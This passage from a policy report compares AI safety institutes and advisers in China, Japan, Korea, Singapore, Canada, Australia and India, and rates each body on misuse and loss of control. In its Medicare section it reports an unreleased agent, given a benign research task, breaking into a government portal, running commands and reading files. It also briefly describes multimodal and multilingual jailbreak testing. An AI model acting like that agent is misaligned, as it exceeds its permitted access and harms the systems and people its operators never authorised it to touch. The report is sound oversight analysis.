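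Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His words closely match the expert committee's 2021 norms. The committee may have shaped official language, but a phrase this general could have come from many other sources.

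According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. His account is more specific than Xinhua's wording, which, as Rediff relays it, refers only to human control in general terms.

The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that the meeting produced a promise of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Those rules give Chinese officials reason to doubt that American AI proposals are only about safety.

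### What the published texts can support

| Body | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| National expert committee | Not rated | Named only |
| TC260 | Studied | Studied |
| Safety association | Urged | Urged |
| State-linked laboratories, as a group | Studied | At least named only |

The expert committee's rating is based on its principle on human control, which is too narrow to support a rating on misuse. TC260's framework covers both loss of control and misuse, and matches them with countermeasures. TC260 worked under the regulator's guidance and addressed much of its advice to companies, so the framework is closer to government guidance for industry than to advice urging a minister to act.

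The safety association only just qualifies for the rating "urged". It asked all governments, including China's, to act against terrorist use of AI and systems that could threaten humanity, but it did so in Paris, in a document with a clear diplomatic purpose. The laboratories do more technical work but receive lower ratings, because publishing a test counts for less than asking ministers to act on it. Their rating for misuse is based on the chemical tests. The evidence on loss of control is weaker, and a published evaluation of whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves would justify a rating of "studied".

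These ratings are less certain than those for Britain or the EU. Xue and Yao may have privately urged China's leaders to prepare for catastrophe without the public knowing. Published warnings are also ambiguous, since officials may approve them to improve China's standing abroad. TC260's texts are better evidence of what the state intends, because regulators have already turned parts of them into standards that companies must follow.

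## Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

China's safety association leaves the technical work to its members, and Japan's AI safety institute began in a similar way, as a small office linking ministries and national laboratories. South Korea, Singapore and Canada also built institutes in 2024 around researchers they already had. None of the four is known to have early access to the leading American models, as Britain does. Much of their published work is about reliability, languages, fake content and helping companies use AI. Canada and Japan have moved closer to catastrophic risk. Canada funds research on keeping AI under human control, and in 2026 Japan planned tests of whether models help people make chemical and biological weapons.

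| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | 2024 | November 2024 |
| Host | IPA, a public information technology agency | ETRI, a state research institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | The innovation ministry |
| Staff | About 30 in March 2026 | 8 at launch, with about 30 planned | Unclear | Unclear |
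| Money | ¥8.8 billion in the 2025 supplementary budget | Unclear | S$50 million for the whole centre | C$50 million over five years |
| Legal basis | Government decision, later backed by a plan under the 2025 AI law | An article of the AI Basic Act | Government designation of an existing centre | Government programme |
| Bodies above or beside it | A council of ministries that the Cabinet Office leads | A presidential council on AI strategy | The two public bodies that fund the centre | An Advisory Council on AI |

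### Japan: from guides to testing

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of the Japanese institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Its overview lists 12 ministries and agencies and five public research organisations as participants (J-AISI, 2026). The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy for the institute. A steering committee handles the institute's projects under the director, Akiko Murakami, who is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

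This arrangement gives the institute contacts across government but makes it slow. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a virtual organisation whose members follow different rules on handling information. The institute also struggles to recruit, partly because of limits on civil servants' pay.

The annual report describes the work of an institute of about 30 people. The institute's best-known publications are a guide to what developers should check in an AI system and a guide to red teaming. In September 2025 it released a free tool that turns both guides into test questions. It has also published guidebooks on data quality, responding to AI incidents, and appointing a chief AI officer. Its working groups with companies cover health care, robotics, data quality and certification.

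The institute defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and of reducing physical, psychological and economic harm. That definition could include a catastrophe, but no heading in the annual report's table of contents is about weapons, AI-assisted attacks or loss of control. The guidebook on incidents comes closest to addressing one, because it assumes that accidents will happen and focuses on limiting the damage.

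The harshest assessment of this record came from the Cabinet Office (内閣府). Its April 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, says that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had produced only guides for companies. The institute had not checked models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. Some of the work under its name came from others, including a national laboratory's dataset for improving the safety of Japanese models' answers and an automatic testing tool built by contractors such as NEC.

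Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already ordered an expansion to 200 people in December 2025, which she described as the British level. The Cabinet Office counted more than 200 staff at the British institute, including 90 specialists. That total is about twice the New York Times' figure from May 2026, so the two counts probably cover different groups. The Japanese roadmap is less ambitious than Takaichi's order, with targets of 60 people in the first year and 100 by the third.

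The institute's funding grew faster than its staff, rising from ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion a year later. Some of it passes through the institute to private contractors. The economy ministry (経済産業省) describes one such programme, which aims to increase private investment in AI, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The programme has eight categories of benchmark (a standard set of test questions), including bias and disinformation, security, AI agents and robotics.

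The Cabinet Office's plan goes further than the ministry's programme because it would have the institute evaluate whether frontier models can help people do serious harm, including by making chemical and biological weapons. The roadmap lists those weapons on the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement, which gives little indication of their relative priority. The staffing plan is a better guide to priorities. Of the 13 officials ministries were to lend, five would work on matters such as guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on AI security and national security.

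#### The AI law and its revision

Japan's AI law came fully into force in September 2025, 19 months after the institute was founded. The first national plan required by the law, adopted that December, called for the institute to roughly double its staff immediately. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to give technical help with investigations under the law into matters such as deepfakes and discriminatory hiring.

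Anthropic's Mythos then changed the government's priorities. The Cabinet revised the plan in July 2026, seven months after adopting it, and called for a much stronger institute that works with foreign agencies and developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reports that the draft had told the institute to evaluate AI's hacking abilities and seek access to the newest models. The institute's secretariat had six teams in March, including separate ones for guides and for standards, but the July overview shows three: planning, evaluation and research, and security.

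Japan's AI law may soon become much stricter. At present the government can only investigate, guide and advise, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group proposed safety and reporting duties for providers of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. The duties would also apply to foreign companies, but companies would face penalties only for failing to report or disobeying an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). By 29 November the government had settled the outline of a bill. A report by the news agency Kyodo, carried by the Chinese portal Sina, lists loss of control among the threats the bill addresses.

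The working group is rated "urged" for misuse because it asked for binding duties against weapons and cyberattacks. The institute is rated "named only" for misuse because planned work does not count as a study. The government has assigned it evaluations of weapons and hacking, but in April it could not yet carry out its own tests. This rating could change quickly. For loss of control, the institute is rated "named only" at most.

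### South Korea: an institute with its own article of law

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. A consortium of companies and universities supports it. Kim Myung-joo, the first director, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and promised that safety rules would not hinder Korean companies expanding abroad.

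The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The Act allows the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that researches and analyses safety risks and works on cooperation, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period (Chung, 2026, in *APAA e-Newsletter (Issue No. 53, June 2026)*). In the amended text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 12 covers the institute and Article 7 covers the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

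The Korean institute is more secure than the other three because it has a basis in an article of law, which a minister cannot repeal by announcement. The law does less to protect the institute's independence, because the minister can choose which body does the work and the institute's parent, ETRI, exists to develop technology.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to using the amount of computing as a measure of risk. It proposes a more specific role for the institute, which would test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. A small team could do this without a developer's permission to see unreleased models, and the findings would be about actual failures. But an institute that tested only deployed systems would have had no reason to examine the unreleased agents that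 attacked Hugging Face.

The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty people took part, and the Koreans presented work on multimodal red teaming, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. In this kind of test, testers combine text with images or sound to try to get past a model's safeguards. For example, a model might refuse a written request but comply when part of the request is in an image.

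That technique is useful against misuse, but testers can apply it to offensive pictures as easily as to weapons. The task in the Act is similarly general. It could cover weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't show that the institute works on either. South Korea's institute therefore has no rating for either risk. A published research agenda or set of test results would be enough to rate it.

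### Singapore: languages and a shared research agenda

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, which already did research at Nanyang Technological University on technologies that make digital systems trustworthy. The centre's page describes a S$50 million grant from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, starting in October 2022. The grant predates the institute and pays for the whole centre, so it does not show how much Singapore spends on AI safety. IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital economy. Its *About Trust Technologies* describes plans for joint research with the American and British institutes.

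The university's description of the institute lists four initial areas of interest: testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. It does not mention weapons or loss of control by name. All four areas could include these risks, but they could equally be about everyday reliability.

Singapore is best known among its partners for multilingual testing, which it has led with Britain in joint exercises. If a developer trains and checks a model's safeguards mostly in English, a request that fails in English may succeed in another language. Testers therefore give the model equivalent requests in several languages and compare the answers. Singapore also runs a red-teaming challenge, and in January 2026 the Japanese institute brought private security companies to it.

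Testing models in several languages can reveal catastrophic risks, depending on what the testers ask. If a model refuses in English to explain how to culture a dangerous virus but explains it in Malay, a terrorist could use that gap. Making more grammatical mistakes in Malay than in English is a problem of quality.

Singapore's most important contribution on advanced AI is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a conference there in April 2025. Researchers from universities, companies and public institutes, including Americans and Chinese, sorted the open problems into three areas:

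- **Assessing risk.** Researchers need better ways to measure what a system can do and how dangerous it is, including tests for hazardous abilities.
- **Building trustworthy systems.** Developers need to specify what they want from a system and make it behave accordingly.
- **Controlling systems in use.** Operators need to monitor a system after deployment and intervene when it goes wrong, even if the system is very capable or works against their efforts.

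Control is therefore much more prominent here than in the institute's own list of interests. Agreement was easier because the text is about research. Someone who thinks loss of control unlikely can still support better monitoring, and American and Chinese laboratories can both benefit from a method for containing agents. The focus on research also makes the text weaker as advice, since ministers can endorse a list of research problems without funding any of the work or restricting any company.

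Singapore rates "studied" for loss of control because its government convened experts to work out a research agenda on the subject. Much of the expertise came from abroad, so the rating reflects Singapore's role as host more than laboratory work at the institute. It rates at least "named only" for misuse because the agenda addresses hazardous abilities. At the 2026 meeting in the same series, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, presented safety as part of Singapore's effort to become a trusted global centre for AI, so industrial adoption remains a large part of the purpose.

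### Canada: grants, government projects and several advisers

Canada announced its institute in Montreal in November 2024, with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The innovation ministry leads the institute, but two other organisations manage most of the research (Brooks, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024; later ministry documents). CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of Canada's AI strategy, gives grants to scientists who propose their own topics. The National Research Council, the government's main research agency, carries out projects that the government chooses.

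The split lets Canada draw on some of the world's best-known AI researchers, few of whom would leave a university for a ministry. But grant-holders pursue their own research questions, so the ministry's urgent questions may go unanswered.

The first ten CIFAR grants were worth C$100,000 each. infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists projects on misinformation, foreign interference, privacy, and making AI systems follow human values. In one, Yoshua Bengio is studying the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. This is directly relevant to loss of control, because an overseer who sees only a model's stated reasons may miss what is driving its behaviour. Two larger projects, on AI-generated evidence in the justice system and on bias against speakers of minority dialects, followed in November 2025. CIFAR's programme awarded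 C$2.4 million that year, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, reports that the government's own stream had started 13 projects. Their topics include deepfake detection, safe robots, tests for AI models, and the risks of autonomous agents. Canada also signed a C$1 million partnership on alignment research with the British institute. That equals the first ten CIFAR grants combined, so work related to control makes up a meaningful part of a small programme.

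Canada's institute names two groups of risks on its page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada): fake content, including impersonation and fraud, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The Logic reported that when the institute opened, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before release. The institute has since signed an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but the alarming incidents of 2026 involved other developers' models.

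Canada also has an Advisory Council on AI, which the government created in 2019 to help it build on the country's strengths in research. Its members come mainly from universities and business. In September 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed a separate task force and gave it about a month to propose ideas for a new national strategy. Safe AI and public trust was one of its themes, along with research, adoption, investment, skills and infrastructure. Members could offer their existing views in a month, but not do new research on a subject as disputed as loss of control.

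Canada also has a chief science advisor, a post Mona Nemer took up in 2017. The ministerial briefing on the institute describes who runs it and who does its research, and mentions no role for the advisor or the council in either. A Canadian scientist with a warning about frontier AI could take it to the institute, the council, the advisor or the minister, but it is unclear who would be responsible for acting on it.

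This report rates the Canadian institute "studied" for loss of control because it supports alignment research and works on autonomous agents. The rating for misuse is "named only". The briefing mentions cyberattacks and bioweapons in its account of the Bletchley summit, but the projects it describes are about fake content, which this report does not count as severe misuse. The council and the task force are not rated because a theme called "safe AI" does not show whether their members considered catastrophic risk.

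### Specialise or follow Britain?

Japan's Cabinet Office divides the institutes into three types: those that build their own ability to test models (Britain and the United States), those that rely on law (the EU and France), and those that work through open-source tools and research communities (Singapore, Canada and South Korea). Japan wants to combine the best of all three, an ambitious goal for an institute with 60 or even 100 people.

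The main argument for specialising is that a copy of the British institute would be of little use without access to unreleased models to test. Japan's agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and exchanging views, but the Cabinet Office's summary does not mention unreleased models. Even Britain's early access was in doubt for a time in 2026, and smaller partners have less to offer the US government in return.

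Supporters of a broader agenda can reply that shared testing makes up for this. Each institute contributes something the others lack, as Canada did with Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and learns from partners with better access. Sharing works well for methods and for models already on the market, but less well for results on whether an unreleased model can help with weapons, which developers and security agencies have good reasons not to share. A government that receives only the conclusion also needs a few experts of its own to judge whether to believe it.

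Small institutes can keep a speciality and still work on catastrophic risk. They can test whether the safeguards that stop models from helping with weapons hold up in their own languages. They can examine freely downloadable models, which are not far behind closed ones, without anyone's permission. They can also fund alignment research, as Canada does, since much of it can use models that are already available.

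The greater danger is that the institutes will choose specialities mainly for their value to industry. According to Murakami's presentation in *JAI-Trust*, 村上 (2026), the Japanese institute aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and preventing threats to national security is listed last among its three roles. Guides for hospitals and robot makers are useful, but companies and standards bodies have their own reasons to write them. Checking whether a model will explain nerve agents in Korean is not profitable, so that work is more likely to need a public institute.

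South Korea, Singapore and Canada should therefore specialise, provided that part of their work covers severe harm. Japan has a stronger reason to build a wider testing capacity, because its planned law would let officials give orders to foreign developers. A regulator that penalises a company has to defend its evidence, and a confidential summary from another country's institute may not be enough.

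## Chief scientists and new institutes in Australia and India

Neither Australia nor India has a company that builds the most capable AI models. Both have a chief scientist who took up AI early and a new safety institute that relies heavily on partners. Australia's advisers began by asking how to apply AI. In June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into a government health website, and ministers now plan binding rules for frontier developers. India's national guidelines list loss of control as a risk of AI, but little work on that risk has followed.

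### Australia's rapid report of 2023

In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Australia's science minister, Ed Husic, asked the National Science and Technology Council for quick advice on generative AI. The prime minister chairs the council, and its executive officer is the Chief Scientist, who was then Cathy Foley. The council commissioned an independent report through the country's learned academies. The report was released on 1 June with a government discussion paper, according to *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023), a web statement by ATSE, the academy for technology and engineering.

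The lead authors, among them the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, had finished by late March. They had to answer two questions. The first was about the opportunities and risks of applying large language models, and related models that also handle images and sound, over the next two, five and ten years. The second was about the strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT appeared.

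The first question covered ten years, so it could have included catastrophic risk, but the word "applying" suggests a school or hospital that uses a model rather than the laboratory that builds it. The second question didn't help either, because there was hardly anything to report. Britain announced its taskforce on the most advanced models only that April. The report deals mainly with technical faults, social harms and Australia's dependence on a few large American companies. It rates at most "named only" for both misuse and loss of control.

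### From guardrails to an institute

In February 2024 the government appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in high-risk settings. That September Husic proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including some for general-purpose models.

Two months later, a Senate committee recommended a law on high-risk AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). According to *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024), the committee thought AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because nobody fully understood what it could do. However, the committee's members were politicians, and the government did not adopt the law they recommended.

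The government reversed course in December 2025, when its National AI Plan stopped work on the mandatory guardrails, as business had wanted (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). According to AAP's *AI on a budget*, the new AI Safety Institute also replaced the longer-term advisory body that the government had promised in 2024. The institute is a team of officials inside the industry department rather than a council.

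The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), assigns the institute two kinds of problem. "Upstream" risks come from what models can do and how developers build and train them. "Downstream" harms are the effects on people when somebody uses a system. For example, a model's ability to plan a cyberattack is an upstream risk, and a hospital's loss of patient records in that attack is a downstream harm.

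This definition is broad enough to include catastrophic risk, but the plan assigns some of the most serious subjects to other agencies. Home Affairs coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology. National security agencies deal with the "future prospect" of artificial general intelligence. The plan lists bias, privacy breaches, disinformation and cyber threats as the emerging risks that the government will respond to.

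### The institute's first work

Ministers announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and it began work early in 2026. The website Failure First gives its budget as A$29.9 million. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives A$29.4 million over four years, or a little over A$7 million a year, and puts the Singaporean institute's budget at about A$11 million a year. Industry minister Tim Ayres told AAP that the Australian institute would advise but not regulate.

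Campaigners had wanted the institute to have a narrower focus. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher at the University of Queensland, argued that an institute must concentrate on risks "likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm". His colleague Michael Noetel pointed out that other parts of government already dealt with current harms and with adoption. At a forum in July 2026, Kate Conroy, the philosopher who heads the institute, described plans to address both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially to marginalised people.

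Even so, the early research at Australia's AI Safety Institute leans towards frontier AI. The institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study what can go wrong when AI agents interact unsupervised, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. It also lists joint tests with other countries of whether agents leak data, commit fraud or pose cyber threats, and agreements with frontier laboratories to collaborate on safety and security.

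A partnership with the British institute, signed in May 2026, covers sharing research findings and possibly exchanging staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. For a team of this size, spending a few months working with the British testers could be more useful than writing another guide for industry.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

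While the institute was still new, one of OpenAI's unreleased models entered a website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament.

OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Then, early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in some accounts), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

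| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, in a review of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, mark its impact as "low" and take the portal offline |
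| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The institute heard so late because nobody had thought to tell it. On 19 September someone from the responsible minister's office asked the agency's head of information security whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because he had been treating the breach as a cyber incident. The minister's representative suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

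The agency's response suited an ordinary security flaw, which requires closing the hole and checking what was taken. It did not address the unusual fact that an AI agent with a research task had decided to break in. The institute's job is to study that kind of behaviour, but it had no automatic role in the process.

### What the inquiry heard, and what changed

Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August 2026, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach. Its terms of reference focused mainly on productivity, adoption, skills and Australia's own AI capability, and included national security among other topics, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

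At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that Sam Altman had declined to appear.

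His admission about the email is the most important thing the committee heard, because if the victim cannot detect a breach, a reporting law depends on the developer to notice and disclose it. OpenAI took about two months just to record this one.

Six days later the committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and security agencies to get early access to new models trained in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that critics accused the government of vetting the letter. If they were right, the government reviewed the most independent public advice on the breach before it was sent.

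On 10 November ministers announced that they would legislate to require frontier companies that want to operate in Australia to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could seek heavy penalties, and the institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm notes that ministers did not specify which companies and models the law would cover.

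The same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The prime minister's department had run the review with the institute and other agencies. One recommendation is that ministers consider compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour", according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a page on the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny. The findings behind the recommendations remain secret.

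The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations. It proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory and increasing the institute's funding, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models abroad might satisfy the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes. That would matter a great deal, since Australia could not have inspected the model in the Medicare portal domestically.

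The dates suggest that Australia's advisers were considering catastrophic risk before the breach. The institute was already studying alignment and groups of agents in July, when Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, warned that powerful models were "already doing things their creators never intended". That same week, the government announced a set of national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton). After September, ministers and members of parliament were prepared to demand more of companies.

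Some advisers barely changed their positions. The Australian Academy of Science, which had helped to convene the 2023 report, responded to the inquiry in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* by asking for public computing power and a levy on AI companies to fund it. This is unsurprising, since the Academy was speaking for researchers who need computers.

### India's adviser and the 2025 guidelines

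India's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, has been more directly involved in AI policy than Australia's Chief Scientist. In 2023 the government put him in charge of an advisory group to develop a regulatory framework for AI suited to India. A subcommittee published a draft in January 2025 that examined how well existing law could handle deepfakes, cyber security, copyright and biased decisions.

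After a public consultation, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave the final drafting to a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Sood launched the result, the India AI Governance Guidelines, in November 2025. They advise against a separate AI law for now, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". They propose three bodies:

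- an AI Governance Group, which brings ministries and regulators together to coordinate policy
- a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which gives that group specialist advice
- the AI Safety Institute, which tests systems, does research and works on standards

The guidelines list loss of control as a separate risk, alongside malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. ("Systemic" has a different meaning here from the one in EU law, and covers disruptions such as those that follow when a few companies dominate the market.) The Australian plan gives loss of control less recognition. The guidelines' remedy is human oversight, particularly in sensitive sectors. An Indian electricity company could follow that advice by keeping an engineer in charge of an AI system that balances the grid, but this would not address the risk of an unreleased model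 escaping from a laboratory in California.

The guidelines also call for a national database of AI incidents and a method of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India. The database could record a case of an AI agent escaping human control if someone reported it. The emphasis on evidence favours work on misuse over loss of control, as the word "demonstrable" does in the American centre's mandate.

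### A hub with partner universities

India announced its institute in January 2025, before the guidelines were finished. The institute is a hub that distributes work to universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI Mission. This avoids the cost of a large central laboratory but, like Canada's grants, may leave the government's urgent questions unanswered.

The first projects under the mission's safety programme dealt with bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning", which removes part of what a model has learned. Later projects included deepfake detection and tools for testing the security of AI systems. Unlearning might one day help remove weapons knowledge from a model, but India did not choose it for that reason. None of these projects is about whether people could lose control of an AI agent, so the guidelines' entry on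 that risk has so far led to very little.

### The summit in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The change of name from "safety" to "impact" roughly matches the change of subject. The organisers arranged the programme around people, planet and progress. Safe and trusted AI was the theme of one of the seven working groups, while others covered topics such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power.

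More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It presents secure and trustworthy AI as a condition for spreading the technology's benefits, and relies on voluntary measures. Leading developers made two promises, neither of which concerns weapons or loss of control over AI: to share anonymised information about how people use AI, and to improve testing in different languages and settings.

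India had a reasonable case for this agenda. Many of the countries present worry more about being left out of AI than about being destroyed by it, and a declaration about access gave them a reason to sign. But as a result, nearly every important government attended a meeting that placed few demands on frontier developers. The meeting took place four months before the agent entered the Medicare portal.

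### The question and the answer

The reports differed partly because the governments asked for different things. In Australia, Husic asked about applying generative AI, and the report he received covered its applications. India's government asked for a framework of regulation and received a careful study of what existing law could cover. In Britain, the Government Office for Science was writing about the future risks of frontier AI, and its scenarios included systems that might evade their evaluators. The British also had more time and better access to the companies, which explains some of the difference.

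Australia provides a cleaner comparison because the government is the same for both its 2023 report and its 2026 review. The 2026 review began with an agent that had broken into a computer system, and recommended considering reports of misaligned behaviour. Three years of progress in AI also separate the two reports. But the subject was hard to avoid in the 2026 review, whereas raising it in the 2023 report would have taken a deliberate effort.

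A chief scientist can raise risks that a minister didn't ask about, and may do so in private. But it takes some confidence to warn about engineered viruses when the minister has asked about chatbots in schools, especially with only a few weeks to write the report. A government that wants advice on catastrophic risk should therefore ask for it explicitly.

| Body | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
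| Australia's Chief Scientist (2023 report) | At most named only | At most named only |
| Temporary AI expert group | Not rated | Not rated |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | At least named only | Studied |
| India's Principal Scientific Adviser and guidelines committee | Named only | Named only |
| India's AI Safety Institute | At most named only | At most named only |

The expert group has no rating because its advice fed into the government's own proposals, which makes its separate views hard to identify. The Australian institute is rated "studied" for its research on alignment and interacting agents. The rapid review would justify a rating of "urged", but several agencies wrote it, and outsiders cannot tell which of them pressed for the passage on misaligned behaviour. The institute's rating on misuse is unsettled because its joint tests cover cyber threats in general. A published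 test involving weapons or essential services would settle it.

### Should present harms come first?

The case for putting present harms first is strongest in countries like Australia and India. Australian officials can prosecute someone who makes a deepfake of a schoolgirl, but they cannot supervise a training run in San Francisco. An Indian university, though unlikely to get access to an unreleased American model, may be the best place in the world to find out whether a system treats speakers of an Indian language unfairly. If a small institute with about A$7 million a year copied Britain's, it could end up doing worse work on a subject Britain already covers, while nobody attends to the harms at home.

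One argument against leaving frontier risks to the countries with frontier developers is that Australia has no such developer and was still exposed to a frontier model. The agent in the Medicare portal came from a foreign company's internal evaluation, and no Australian had chosen to use it. A virus designed with a model's help would cross borders just as easily. If countries without developers leave these risks to others, their safety will depend on governments their citizens don't elect.

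The portal was old and badly protected, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Better maintenance might have stopped it. Home Affairs seems to agree in part, since it has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The breach is good evidence that failures of control can cross borders, but it is little help in judging how bad they could become, because the agent did nothing close to catastrophic.

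Repairing old government websites protects people from criminals now and from AI agents in the future. A country that cannot inspect a foreign laboratory can still set conditions for selling in its market, as Australia now proposes. India has many more potential customers than Australia, so it could probably demand more, but its guidelines do not call for access or compulsory incident reports from frontier developers. An institute in either country needs enough people who understand frontier models to advise on those conditions and recognise when a company has not met them.

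## International scientific panels and the network of institutes

Governments pool expert knowledge about AI mainly through a United Nations scientific panel, the International AI Safety Report and a network of AI safety institutes. This lets a small institute that cannot examine a frontier model use what experts elsewhere have found. Both the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report still cover catastrophic risk, partly because governments do not approve the wording. Texts that many governments negotiate tend to lose whatever one of them dislikes. Governments have had more influence over what these bodies may study, who belongs to them and what they are called.

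### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI's risks. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on them. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (DSIT, 2025), in January 2025. Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a permanent international home. For the second edition, in February 2026, staff from Britain's AI Security Institute shared the secretariat's work with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio advises.

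Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts, and outside specialists reviewed the early ones.
2. The team sent a combined draft to a panel of experts whom governments had nominated, a group of senior researchers, civil society groups, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.
3. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the result.

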